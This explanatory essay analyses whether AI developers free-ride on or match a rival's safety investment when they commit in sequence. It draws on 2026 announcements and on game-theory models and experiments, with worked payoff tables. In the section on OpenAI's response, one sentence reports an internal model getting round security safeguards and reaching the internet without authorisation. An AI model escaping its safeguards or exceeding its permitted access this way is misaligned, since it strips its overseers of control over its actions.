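# Free-riding on rivals' safety investment when AI developers move in sequence

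## What it means to move second on safety

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide at different times how much to spend on making them safe. One company may commit publicly to a level of spending before a competitor sets its own budget. The competitor may then be able to spend less, because the first company has already removed part of the danger. Economists call this free-riding. They have studied it mostly in other settings that share features with AI development, where people contribute in turn to something that benefits everyone or rivals spend in turn to win a prize.

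The first mover is the developer that commits to its safety spending first, and the second mover chooses its own after seeing that commitment. Safety spending means money, computing power, staff or delay that lowers the chance of harm but does not help a developer win the competition. Speed spending means resources that raise its chance of winning.

Anthropic made a first move of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers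 that make up a trained model). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Dozens of engineers had also left capability work for safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

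A rival that reads the announcement before setting its own safety budget can respond in three broad ways. It can spend less, either because Anthropic's caution has reduced the danger to everyone or because the six weeks give it a chance to get ahead. It can match Anthropic's caution, as it might match recklessness on another occasion. Or it can spend what it would have spent anyway.

OpenAI's response that day does not show which reply it chose. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how smart AI systems may become. Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI, but an essay published the same day does not show how much the company will spend on safety. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without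 authorisation. If the sequence starts in September, OpenAI moved first and Anthropic second.

### Order of moves and position in the race

Game theorists use "leader" for the player who moves first, while writers on technology races use it for the company that is ahead. "First mover" is also ambiguous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses it for the first company to bring a technology to market, which may gain patents, scarce talent and customers who find it costly to switch. In what follows, "first mover" and "second mover" refer only to the order in which developers commit to safety spending. The developer ahead in capability is called the front-runner, and the one behind is called the laggard.

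Either the front-runner or the laggard can move first. A front-runner may pause and leave the laggard to decide whether to use the opening, or a laggard may adopt a costly safeguard and leave the front-runner to decide whether to follow. Position in the race still affects what happens next, and two sources discuss its effects without addressing who commits first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that a company pulls others towards responsible practices more strongly when it is ahead, though he thinks it also has some pull when behind. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finishing line, the larger the front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

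Some theoretical models have a clear order of moves but no race. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a generalist developer invests in a technology's performance and safety, and specialists invest after it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider sets its safety investment, and the firms that build on the model then choose how much to add. Only the downstream firms are harmed by accidents, for example through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and they pay the provider a negotiated fee. A downstream firm that spends little on safety is therefore relying on a supplier it pays, whereas competing developers have no such contract and the second mover pays the first nothing for any protection it receives.

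### Whom safety spending protects

How much a rival is protected depends on what the first mover invests in. Precautions on the first mover's own system, such as testing a model before release or guarding its weights against theft, protect that system's users and the public. They don't make the rival's model any safer, so they help the rival only against harms that would have reached it too, such as a catastrophe, an attacker's use of a stolen model, or a scandal that brings restrictions on the whole industry.

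Amodei writes that other companies can adopt technical safety methods once a developer has published them. The second mover then pays only to apply a method, not to discover it, so its lower spending doesn't necessarily make its system less safe. Askell and colleagues list free-riding on the front-runner's research and development among the ordinary advantages of entering a market late. Free-riding does harm before the research exists, if each developer leaves it to the others and nobody does it.

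The value of delaying training or release depends on who delays. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows this with a model in which two firms each choose a development speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), so neither is a first mover. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier F is the higher of the two capabilities, K₁ and K₂. A safety threshold S, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Once F exceeds S, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk never falls as the gap F − S widens, and it may rise.

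If the front-runner pauses, F stays constant while S advances, so the gap narrows for both firms until the laggard catches up and advances the frontier. If the laggard pauses, F does not change and no one is immediately safer. This follows from the assumption that only the most capable system matters. If any sufficiently capable model could do serious damage, a laggard's delay also protects people.

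### Free-riding and corner-cutting

A developer free-rides when it spends less on safety because a rival's safety spending already protects it, and cuts corners when it spends less to go faster. An observer sees a smaller safety budget in both cases, and after a rival's delay the same company may have both motives.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which companies can cut corners on safety but cannot free-ride on each other's caution. In each round, a company develops safely and advances by 1.0, or unsafely and advances by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more within the round, whatever the other company does. At the end, the company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, and only then does its accumulated risk of a setback take effect. That risk is private, meaning one company's caution does not make the other safer, so a player who chooses the unsafe option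 cannot be free-riding.

Most writing about competitive pressure on AI safety is about cutting corners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. A company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments may face the same trade-off if they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

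Askell and colleagues had described the mechanism seven years earlier. When one company cuts its safety work to develop faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others reason to cut too. Every company can end up in roughly the place it would have held anyway, but with a more dangerous product. Askell and colleagues noted that this happens only if being first to market brings a real reward, and that in many industries later entrants do better.

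A monopolist with no rivals to free-ride on would also underspend on safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company has little reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Racing and free-riding call for different remedies. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies do not race each other to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. A smaller reward for arriving first would also weaken the motive to cut corners, but it would do little about free-riding, which can occur even when nobody is in a hurry. To discourage free-riding, there has to be some loss to the second mover if it does not contribute, for instance because the other developers contribute only if it does its share.

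### A two-by-two example

An invented example with no race in it shows how free-riding works and why the first mover may be the one who free-rides. Two developers each start with 10 units and choose High or Low safety spending. High costs 3. An accident would hurt both developers, and the expected loss to each is 8 if neither chooses High, 0 if both do, and x if only one does. The table gives the first mover's payoff and then the second mover's, for three values of x.

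| First mover | Second mover | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| High | Low | 5, 8 | 3, 6 | 0, 3 |
| Low | High | 8, 5 | 6, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Low | Low | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last decision first. When x = 2, one developer's effort removes most of the danger. If the first mover chooses High, the second mover gets 7 from High and 8 from Low, so it chooses Low. If the first mover chooses Low, the second mover gets 5 from High and 2 from Low, so it chooses High. The first mover foresees both replies and expects 5 from High and 8 from Low, so it chooses Low and leaves the second mover to make the safety effort that protects them both.

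This outcome is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first mover correctly foresees the second mover's best reply and chooses accordingly. Each player's plan must be the best available at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches, which rules out empty threats. The second mover would like to announce that it will stay Low whatever happens. If the first mover believed this, it would choose High, since 5 is better than 2, and the second mover would collect 8. But the threat is empty because, if the first mover chose Low, the second mover would do better by choosing High.

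With x = 7, one developer's safety effort achieves almost nothing alone. The second mover now matches the first, answering High with High (for a payoff of 7 rather than 3) and Low with Low (2 rather than 0). The first mover foresees this and chooses High, so both spend on safety. With x = 4, the second mover chooses High whatever the first mover does, and the first mover again does best by choosing High.

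The pattern comes from how much a developer gains by its own spending, which is 5 − x when the other developer is Low and x − 3 when the other is High. When x is below 4, one developer's spending makes the other's less worthwhile, so their efforts are strategic substitutes. Above 4, it makes the other's more worthwhile, and their efforts are strategic complements. At x = 0, called the best-shot case, joint safety equals the highest individual level, so one careful developer is enough. Joint safety equals the lowest individual level at x = 8, the weakest-link case, where a single careful developer doesn't help.

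The example leaves out the prize for winning. Economists often add one using a lottery contest, or Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

### When a move counts as first

A developer that decides earlier is the first mover only if its rival can see what it has done and the choice is hard to reverse. If the rival cannot see the choice, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously. In the example with x = 2, either developer could then end up as the one that pays for safety, and deciding earlier gives no advantage.

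Anthropic's delay meets the first condition only in part. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day training starts. But it also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence for a rival than the essay that followed five weeks later. More generally, Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of what they know about safety problems in training and results from internal tests undisclosed, so a second mover often has to respond to an announcement while guessing at the budget behind it.

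The second mover's guess about its rival's safety effort can be wrong. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that both companies have let evaluators in but stopped short of full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. If OpenAI was matching Anthropic, it matched a promise that was larger than what Anthropic went on to deliver.

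Some kinds of safety spending are easier to reverse than others. A developer cannot withdraw a published method from people who have read it. It also cannot recover the weeks it has already lost to a pause, though it can make up some of the progress. UA.News reports, for example, that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during its delay. A developer can move staff back to capability work at any time. It can also cancel the rest of a pause, and Anthropic alone decides when its pause ends.

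It is harder to commit to a low safety budget than to a high one. In the x = 2 example, the first mover profits from choosing Low only if it can't raise its spending later. If it can, and the second mover waits, both get 2, and the first mover would do better to spend and get 5. A developer can spend money on safety that it can't get back, but it has few ways to commit to never spending more. Perhaps the closest it can come is to publish a model's weights with weak safeguards, since it can't recall the copies.

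## The case that developers free-ride on a rival's safety

An AI catastrophe could hurt the rivals of the company that caused it, so safety spending that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits every developer. Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, and they expect people to provide too little of it.

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series of essays on modelling AI governance, applies this reasoning to AI developers. In its model, developers choose safety and performance at the same time, so nobody moves first. Each developer has its own chance of causing a disaster, and a single disaster harms everyone. Safety spending therefore helps a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself, and if the money comes out of performance, it also makes the developer easier to beat.

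In the essay's numerical example, two developers each earn 1 if both act safely. A risky action triples a developer's payoff but adds a one-in-two chance that everyone gets nothing. A developer that takes the risk alone can expect 1.5 and leaves the other with 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. Both take it, because the risky action has the higher expected payoff whatever the other developer does. The outcome would be the same if one moved first, since the second mover would take the risk in either case. The example shows why developers may be less safe than they would all like, but it isn't free-riding in the strict sense, because neither developer's decision to take the risk depends on the other being careful.

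Free-riding in the strict sense requires that one developer's safety spending replace another's. The simplest way to model this is to assume that only the total of the developers' safety budgets matters. If safety efforts combine in other ways, developers respond differently to each other's spending. The assumption is more realistic for research that everyone can use than for precautions a developer takes with its own models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger that developers impose on each other and the contest between them as separate parts of the pressure to race. The model that follows includes only the shared danger and leaves out the contest to win.

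### A first mover that spends nothing

In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, an early draft of his 1994 article on the subject, Varian (1990) asked what happens when two people pay for a public good one after the other, each knowing how much the other values it.

In one of his examples, each player's benefit grows with the logarithm of the total, so every extra unit is worth less than the one before. Applied to safety, developer i gets vᵢ ln(G) − gᵢ, where gᵢ is its own safety spending, G is the total, and vᵢ measures how much it values safety. One more unit of safety is worth v₂/G to the second mover and costs it 1. It therefore keeps spending until the total reaches v₂, and its reply to the first mover is

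g₂ = max(v₂ − g₁, 0).

For every unit the first mover spends, the second mover spends one less, until it spends nothing. (In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build on another company's model respond similarly to their provider, which moves first.) This is the familiar worry that a careful developer's rival will free-ride. But the first mover can foresee this response, and knows that anything it spends up to v₂ adds nothing to total safety and only saves the second mover money.

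Suppose developer A has v = 20 and developer B has v = 10. If they choose simultaneously, A spends 20 and B spends nothing, because A wants more safety than B, which is satisfied at 10. The table shows some of the budgets A could commit to if it moved first.

| A's spending (first mover) | B's reply (second mover) | Total safety | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
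| 5 | 5 | 10 | 41.1 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 36.1 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 39.9 | 30.0 |

A does best by committing to invest nothing in safety. B then invests in 10 units, so total safety is half what it would have been if both had chosen at the same time. The total that maximises their combined payoff is 30, so they would have invested too little even then, and A's moving first widens the shortfall.

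As in the two-by-two example, the first mover makes the other developer pay for safety by spending nothing itself, though here the first mover, A, cares more about safety than B does. A could not do this if both developers chose at the same time, because B would not believe that A was going to spend nothing.

If B moves first instead, it also commits to nothing, but A then spends 20, so the total is the same as with simultaneous choice. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants more of the good to let the person who values it least go first. He also found that this person would pay more to go first. In the example, moving first rather than second is worth 6.1 to A and 16.9 to B, since B would free-ride on a much bigger spender. If developers could bid for the right to commit first, B would win and the harmful order would not arise.

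A first mover that cares much more about safety than its rival will provide all of it, and the rival will free-ride. Developer A's payoff is v₁ ln(v₁) − v₁ if it provides everything and v₁ ln(v₂) if it leaves safety to B. The first is larger only when ln(v₁/v₂) is greater than 1, which means v₁ must be more than about 2.72 times v₂. With v₂ at 10, raising v₁ from 27 to 28 therefore raises total safety from 10 to 28.

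Uncertainty about the rival's value, v, can also lead a first mover to free-ride. Suppose A has v = 40. If A is sure that B has v = 10, it spends 40. But if there is a 40% chance that B has v = 30 instead, A's expected payoff is slightly higher from spending nothing (109.7) than from spending 40 (107.6). If A spends nothing, there is a 60% chance that total safety spending is 10, instead of the 40 A would have provided alone.

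The one-for-one reply depends on the assumption that a developer values money the same however much it has already spent. Varian found that even without this assumption, sequential choice never produces more of the good than simultaneous choice.

The assumption that the first mover can commit to a permanently low budget, noted in the previous section, is harder to defend for AI. Once B has spent 10, A would gain by adding another 10 (its payoff would rise from 46.1 to 49.9), and if B expects this, it will not spend. The more likely result is then the same as under simultaneous choice, where the developer that cares more pays for everything and the other free-rides, whichever announced its budget first.

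### How students played the game

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's model on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student in a pair received 17 tokens per round and divided them between a private account, which paid only that student 50 points a token, and a shared account, which paid both students. Each extra token in the shared account paid less than the last. The shared account paid one student, called HIGH, more than the other, called LOW.

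If its partner contributed nothing, a selfish HIGH player would contribute 15 tokens, and a selfish LOW player would contribute 6 in the first of two settings and 2 in the second. In both settings, some pairs chose simultaneously, in others HIGH chose first, and in the rest LOW chose first. A first mover committed to a contribution, and the second mover saw it before choosing. The students kept the same role for 15 rounds but changed partners at random each round and never learned who they were playing, so they could not build reputations. Their pay depended on one randomly chosen round and averaged £12.69.

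Theory predicts that the order of moves matters only in the first setting. There, a HIGH player who moves first should contribute nothing and leave LOW to contribute 6. In the second setting, LOW would contribute so little that HIGH should provide all 15 tokens whatever the order of moves. The table compares the predicted points per round with the players' average earnings.

| Setting | Order | Predicted tokens (HIGH, LOW) | HIGH's points: predicted / actual | LOW's points: predicted / actual |
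|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simultaneous | 15, 0 | 1150 / 1289 | 1555 / 1311 |
| First | LOW first | 15, 0 | 1150 / 1293 | 1555 / 1269 |
| First | HIGH first | 0, 6 | 1340 / 1203 | 890 / 1228 |
| Second | Simultaneous | 15, 0 | 1150 / 1230 | 1470 / 1302 |
| Second | LOW first | 15, 0 | 1150 / 1321 | 1470 / 1219 |
| Second | HIGH first | 15, 0 | 1150 / 1164 | 1470 / 1373 |

The totals moved in the direction Varian predicted. In the first setting, pairs contributed an average of 14.3 tokens when they chose simultaneously, 13.3 when LOW moved first and 10.2 when HIGH moved first. The drop when HIGH moved first was statistically significant and lasted through the final rounds. In the second setting, the order of moves made no significant difference to the total, which averaged 14.3 tokens.

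But the players rarely split contributions as the theory predicts. When HIGH moved first in the first setting, only 7% of games ended with the predicted split, in which HIGH contributes nothing and LOW contributes 6. Contributions totaled 10.2, well above the predicted 6. HIGH players also didn't benefit from moving first. They earned 1203 points on average, less than in either of the other two orders.

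Second movers often contributed less than their own best reply. When LOW moved first in the first setting, HIGH did this in 49% of games. Gächter and colleagues interpret this as punishment. The first contributions support that interpretation, since LOW had contributed only 0, 1 or 2 tokens in 65% of those games. If the students had simply been confused, low replies should have become rarer with practice, but they became more common.

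Second movers also gave up little by punishing. By the experiment's payoff formula, a HIGH player who answered a contribution of zero with 10 tokens, when the best reply was 15, lost about 35 points and reduced the first mover's payoff by about 190. An AI developer that punished a rival this way would leave a shared danger in place and might lose much more.

Punishment was less common in the order that Varian warns about. When HIGH moved first in the first setting, LOW contributed less than its best reply in only 9% of games and more in 31%. Few first movers tried to free-ride, and Gächter and colleagues suggest this may be because they expected punishment. The contributions alone don't show whether first movers feared punishment or wanted to be fair.

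The students came closest to the theory when HIGH moved first in the second setting. HIGH contributed nearly everything, LOW free-rode, and HIGH earned almost exactly the predicted amount. For a more even split, LOW would have had to reward HIGH's generosity by contributing more than its own interest required, and few LOW players did. When LOW moved first, the payoff rules and the prediction were the same, but HIGH earned 157 points more because it could respond when LOW contributed little.

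This is the best experimental support for the fear that a careful developer's rival will free-ride. The second mover free-rode when the first mover valued the shared good so much that it would pay anyway. A developer that will spend heavily on safety whatever its rivals do is in a similar position. One that spends little to make a rival spend more is closer to the first movers whom the students punished. However, anonymous students playing for about £13 are very different from companies that know each other, interact repeatedly and answer to investors.

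Gächter and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in which the two players valued the shared good almost equally and the totals under sequential and simultaneous choice were very similar by the end. So Varian's predicted loss seems to need players who value the good quite differently, but not so differently that the keener one contributes regardless. The harmful order may also be rare when people can choose their own timing. In a follow-up experiment that gave players this choice, Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) found that people who valued the good highly avoided committing early to a low contribution. Players tended to delay their contributions instead.

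### Waiting for a rival to find out

Developers may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm chooses whether to release or wait without seeing the other's choice, so the order of moves is not fixed in advance. If only one releases, it becomes the first mover, but it has committed to a release, not a safety budget.

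A product is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with a safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. The firm then pays L in liability, though the harm to society may be far greater. Both firms learn from the release whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and it causes no further harm.

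A firm that waits can use the first period to test the product internally before release (beta testing). The test catches an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one, so a clean result makes the product more likely to be safe but doesn't prove that it is. Only the firm that runs the test sees the result.

The waiting firm may also learn from its rival. Many AI products are built on similar underlying models, so a flaw in one product makes a flaw in another more likely. The formal model represents this with a correlation, ρ, between the two firms' risks. The waiting firm learns nothing about its own product from the rival's release if ρ = 0, and everything if ρ = 1.

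In the second period, the waiting firm decides whether to enter. If both firms are then selling, the one that released earlier keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half. A firm that waits therefore gains information but loses some customers.

An example built from the model's formulas shows that the balance can go either way. It assumes that the risks are perfectly correlated, λ = 0.58, L = 1 and both periods count equally. The table gives one firm's expected profit, multiplied by 100, for each pair of first-period choices. In the first column of profits, the test catches 80% of unsafe products and an early release secures 60% of the later market. In the second, these figures are 95% and 90%.

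| This firm | Its rival | β = 0.8, k = 0.6 | β = 0.95, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Releases | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Waits | Releases | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| Releases | Waits | 9.2 | 21.8 |
| Waits | Waits | 10.6 | 18.2 |

With the weaker test and the smaller head start, each firm prefers to wait whatever its rival does, so both wait and together earn 21.1. They would earn 26.0 if at least one released early, because a release would settle the question their tests leave open. But each would rather have the other take the risk. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

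With the better test and the larger head start, each firm instead prefers to release early whatever its rival does. This is the model's race to the bottom, in which both firms release early and earn 26.0 together, although they would earn 36.4 if both waited. By waiting, they would learn most of what they need to know from the tests, but neither is willing to let the other reach customers first.

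Sometimes one firm releases its product first and the other waits. If λ is 0.56 in the example with the weaker test, the first firm expects a profit of 14.4 and the second expects 17.6. The second firm expects more because it enters only if its rival's product proves safe.

Firms can also race out of fear alone. When a firm learns more from its own test than it would from a rival's release, it has no reason to wait for the rival's news, and the rival's early release makes its own early release more attractive. Both firms may then release early in equilibrium, even though they both prefer another equilibrium in which both wait. Choi and colleagues link the early releases to the fear of missing out.

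Choi and colleagues also examine how rising risk changes the outcome when an immediate release loses money on average. At the lower end of that range, a race to the bottom can occur. At higher risk, the problem becomes insufficient entry, and at still higher risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. A bigger head start favours racing. Greater similarity between the products tends to make both racing and insufficient entry more likely, because it makes a rival's release more informative and makes two safe products more likely to compete for the same customers.

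"Insufficient" here means less than would maximize the firms' combined profit. If a catastrophe would do enough damage to society, and the second period does not count for much more than the first, society does best when neither firm releases early. A firm that waits to learn from its rival is then acting in the public interest, and the danger comes from the rival that releases. Free-riding on safety spending has no such benefit because it leaves everyone less protected.

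The model does not cover that kind of free-riding. Testing is free, firms cannot pay to make it more accurate, and Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety to future research. However, when the risks are perfectly correlated and a rival has already released, the waiting firm learns nothing more from its own test. If testing cost money, the firm could skip it and rely on its rival's experience, although the public would already have borne the risk of that release.

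## The case that developers match a rival's caution or recklessness

The free-riding models mostly leave out competition between developers. When developers compete, a rival's caution lets them be cautious with less risk of falling behind. When Anthropic put off pretraining for at least six weeks, a competitor could also have spent six weeks on safety without losing ground to Anthropic. If Anthropic had sped up instead, the competitor could have lost its position by spending those six weeks on safety. If developers cut safety mainly because they fear being beaten, the second mover's safety spending should rise and fall with the first mover's.

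The difficulty with this argument is that a rival's pause also gives a second mover that would have tied the chance to finish ahead, perhaps by being only slightly less careful than the first. In most formal models of this problem, developers choose at the same time, but some of the payoffs can be used to work out what happens when one commits first.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster. The losers' precautions don't matter, because only the winner's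 system is used.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, and at e = 1 the two are equally bad.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the front-runner leads by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. The laggard's expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses, where e is the enmity between the teams. It prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the front-runner can choose up to that much safety without being overtaken. A bigger lead or less enmity raises this limit, up to the maximum of 1.

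More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster can rise when teams know more about their position in the race.

In their model, the teams choose simultaneously. The table shows what the same payoffs imply if one team commits first, for a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5.

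| Order | Front-runner's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Front-runner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.2 | 0.1 | Front-runner | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Front-runner first | 1 | just under 0.9 | Laggard | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Laggard first | 1 | 1 | Front-runner | 1 | 0.5 |

Whichever team moves first, its caution leads the other to be cautious too. If the front-runner commits to full safety, the laggard overtakes it by giving up only a little safety. If the laggard commits to full safety, the front-runner can win without giving up any. Both teams do better moving in either order than choosing simultaneously, though each would rather move second.

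The front-runner's willingness to commit to full safety first depends on enmity (e). At e = 0.9, it would get 0.09 by doing so and letting the laggard pass, but 0.11 by choosing the low level of safety that keeps it ahead, so it chooses low safety. A laggard that moves first still commits to full safety, because it cannot win against this front-runner and wants the winner to be as safe as possible. In this model, the front-runner fully matches the laggard's caution while the laggard exploits the front-runner's caution, contrary to Amodei's view that a front-runner has more influence.

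These results depend on commitments that nobody can undo. Suppose the front-runner has chosen full safety and the laggard 0.89. The front-runner could then lower its safety to 0.98 and win, the laggard could answer with 0.87, and they could keep undercutting each other down to the low safety levels of the simultaneous game. A pause that the first mover can end at any time does little to prevent this.

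### The most reckless player

In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every developer's system is used, so the least restricted one sets the risk for everyone, as in the weakest-link case. Each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, x. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, developer i wins with probability

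xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α).

When α = 1, this is a lottery contest in which the developers' strengths replace spending. A higher α makes a small advantage more decisive. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains π from winning, where π may differ between players.

All players move at once, and in any equilibrium without randomisation they choose equally tight restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. This is because a player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger.

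Whether a common level of restrictions can last depends only on the player that values winning most, which Polborn calls the most reckless. If that player would not gain by loosening its restrictions, no other player would. Complete recklessness can always last, because a player that tightened its restrictions alone would make no one safer. Safer common levels may also last if the most reckless player has enough to lose by loosening its restrictions.

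In Polborn's example, the risk rises in proportion to x, and the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% when α = 3 and 42% when α = 30. A developer with no rivals would take no risk.

More competitors make this race safer, unlike the one in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, where more teams mean a smaller lead for the front-runner. With five players and α = 3, the risk falls to 4.5%. A small loosening of safety is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it.

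Polborn remarks in a footnote that if players moved in sequence, only the safest equilibrium of the simultaneous game would remain. The table tests this claim with the payoffs from his example, for two players and α = 3. It shows the risk each player accepts, meaning the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe. Payoffs are multiplied by 100.

| Risk the first mover accepts | Risk the second mover accepts | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff |
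|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | −1.3 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 4.6% | −2.5 | 2.9 |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 10% | −5.5 | −5.5 |

Above 6.7%, the second mover takes exactly as much risk as the first mover. Below 6.7%, it takes less risk when the first mover is more cautious, but always more than the first mover, to improve its chance of winning.

At α = 3, the prize is too small to make up for the danger of competing for it, so the first mover does best to accept almost no risk and concede the contest. The second mover then needs very little risk to win, and the danger almost disappears. Polborn's remark does hold for the same stakes in a lottery contest (α = 1), where the first mover prefers to compete and both accept a risk of 2.3%.

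Here too, the concession has to be irrevocable. Otherwise, once the second mover had accepted a risk of 2.2%, the first could loosen its own restrictions to match and have an even chance of winning without adding to the danger. Companies with investors to satisfy may also find conceding much less attractive than it is in the model, where the loser's payoff is zero.

Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing in itself. If loosening them required costly investment, he expects that players who valued winning about equally would still choose the same level of restriction, but a player who cared much less about winning might choose a safer level.

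### A laggard that keeps racing

Real developers can keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do the same, without making commitments. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does, with α greater than β. (This α is unrelated to Polborn's.) The safety threshold advances at a fraction g of full speed.

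Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can both stay safe by moving at the threshold's pace, or both race ahead of it. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) as long as they avoid a disaster. When the effective hazard of racing, roughly the average rate at which racing causes disaster, is below this increase in growth, the firms race and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium.

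If its rival will race regardless, a firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by keeping to the safe speed. When the hazard is higher than that, both firms racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, each firm matches what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or keeping to the safe speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1.

The firms match each other in this way only when they are level. In the equilibrium with restraint, a laggard always races at full speed until it catches up. The front-runner may pause at once, race on for a while before pausing, or never pause, depending on its lead and how far it is past the safety threshold. If it pauses first, it should expect the laggard to close the gap. The laggard's racing adds no danger while it is behind, because only the more capable system creates risk. Its speed also makes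 the front-runner more willing to pause, since a slower laggard would keep the front-runner waiting longer.

The laggard's behavior after catching up matters more. In one of the paper's examples, the front-runner slows to the safe speed, but the laggard keeps racing even after drawing level. The front-runner earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, so slowing down is a mistake. The same slowdown could be the better choice if both firms kept to the safe speed once they were level.

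Restraint is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's latest work. In another version of the model, a system stays hidden until it is deployed after a fixed delay, so a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, joint restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. When the hazard is high enough, joint restraint can last however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival cannot see its work.

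### When a laggard gambles

A laggard that rushes is more worrying if its own system can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing for a strategic advantage through a technology such as AI-powered weapons. In each period, both states see how much the other knows about the technology, then choose at the same time whether to deploy it and in which version. More powerful versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn to deploy the same capability more safely.

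A laggard can gamble on technology it barely understands or wait until it catches up. Under the main conditions that Stafford and colleagues examine, it gambles when losing would be very bad for it and its less advanced technology has a good chance of deciding the contest. The front-runner may then take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

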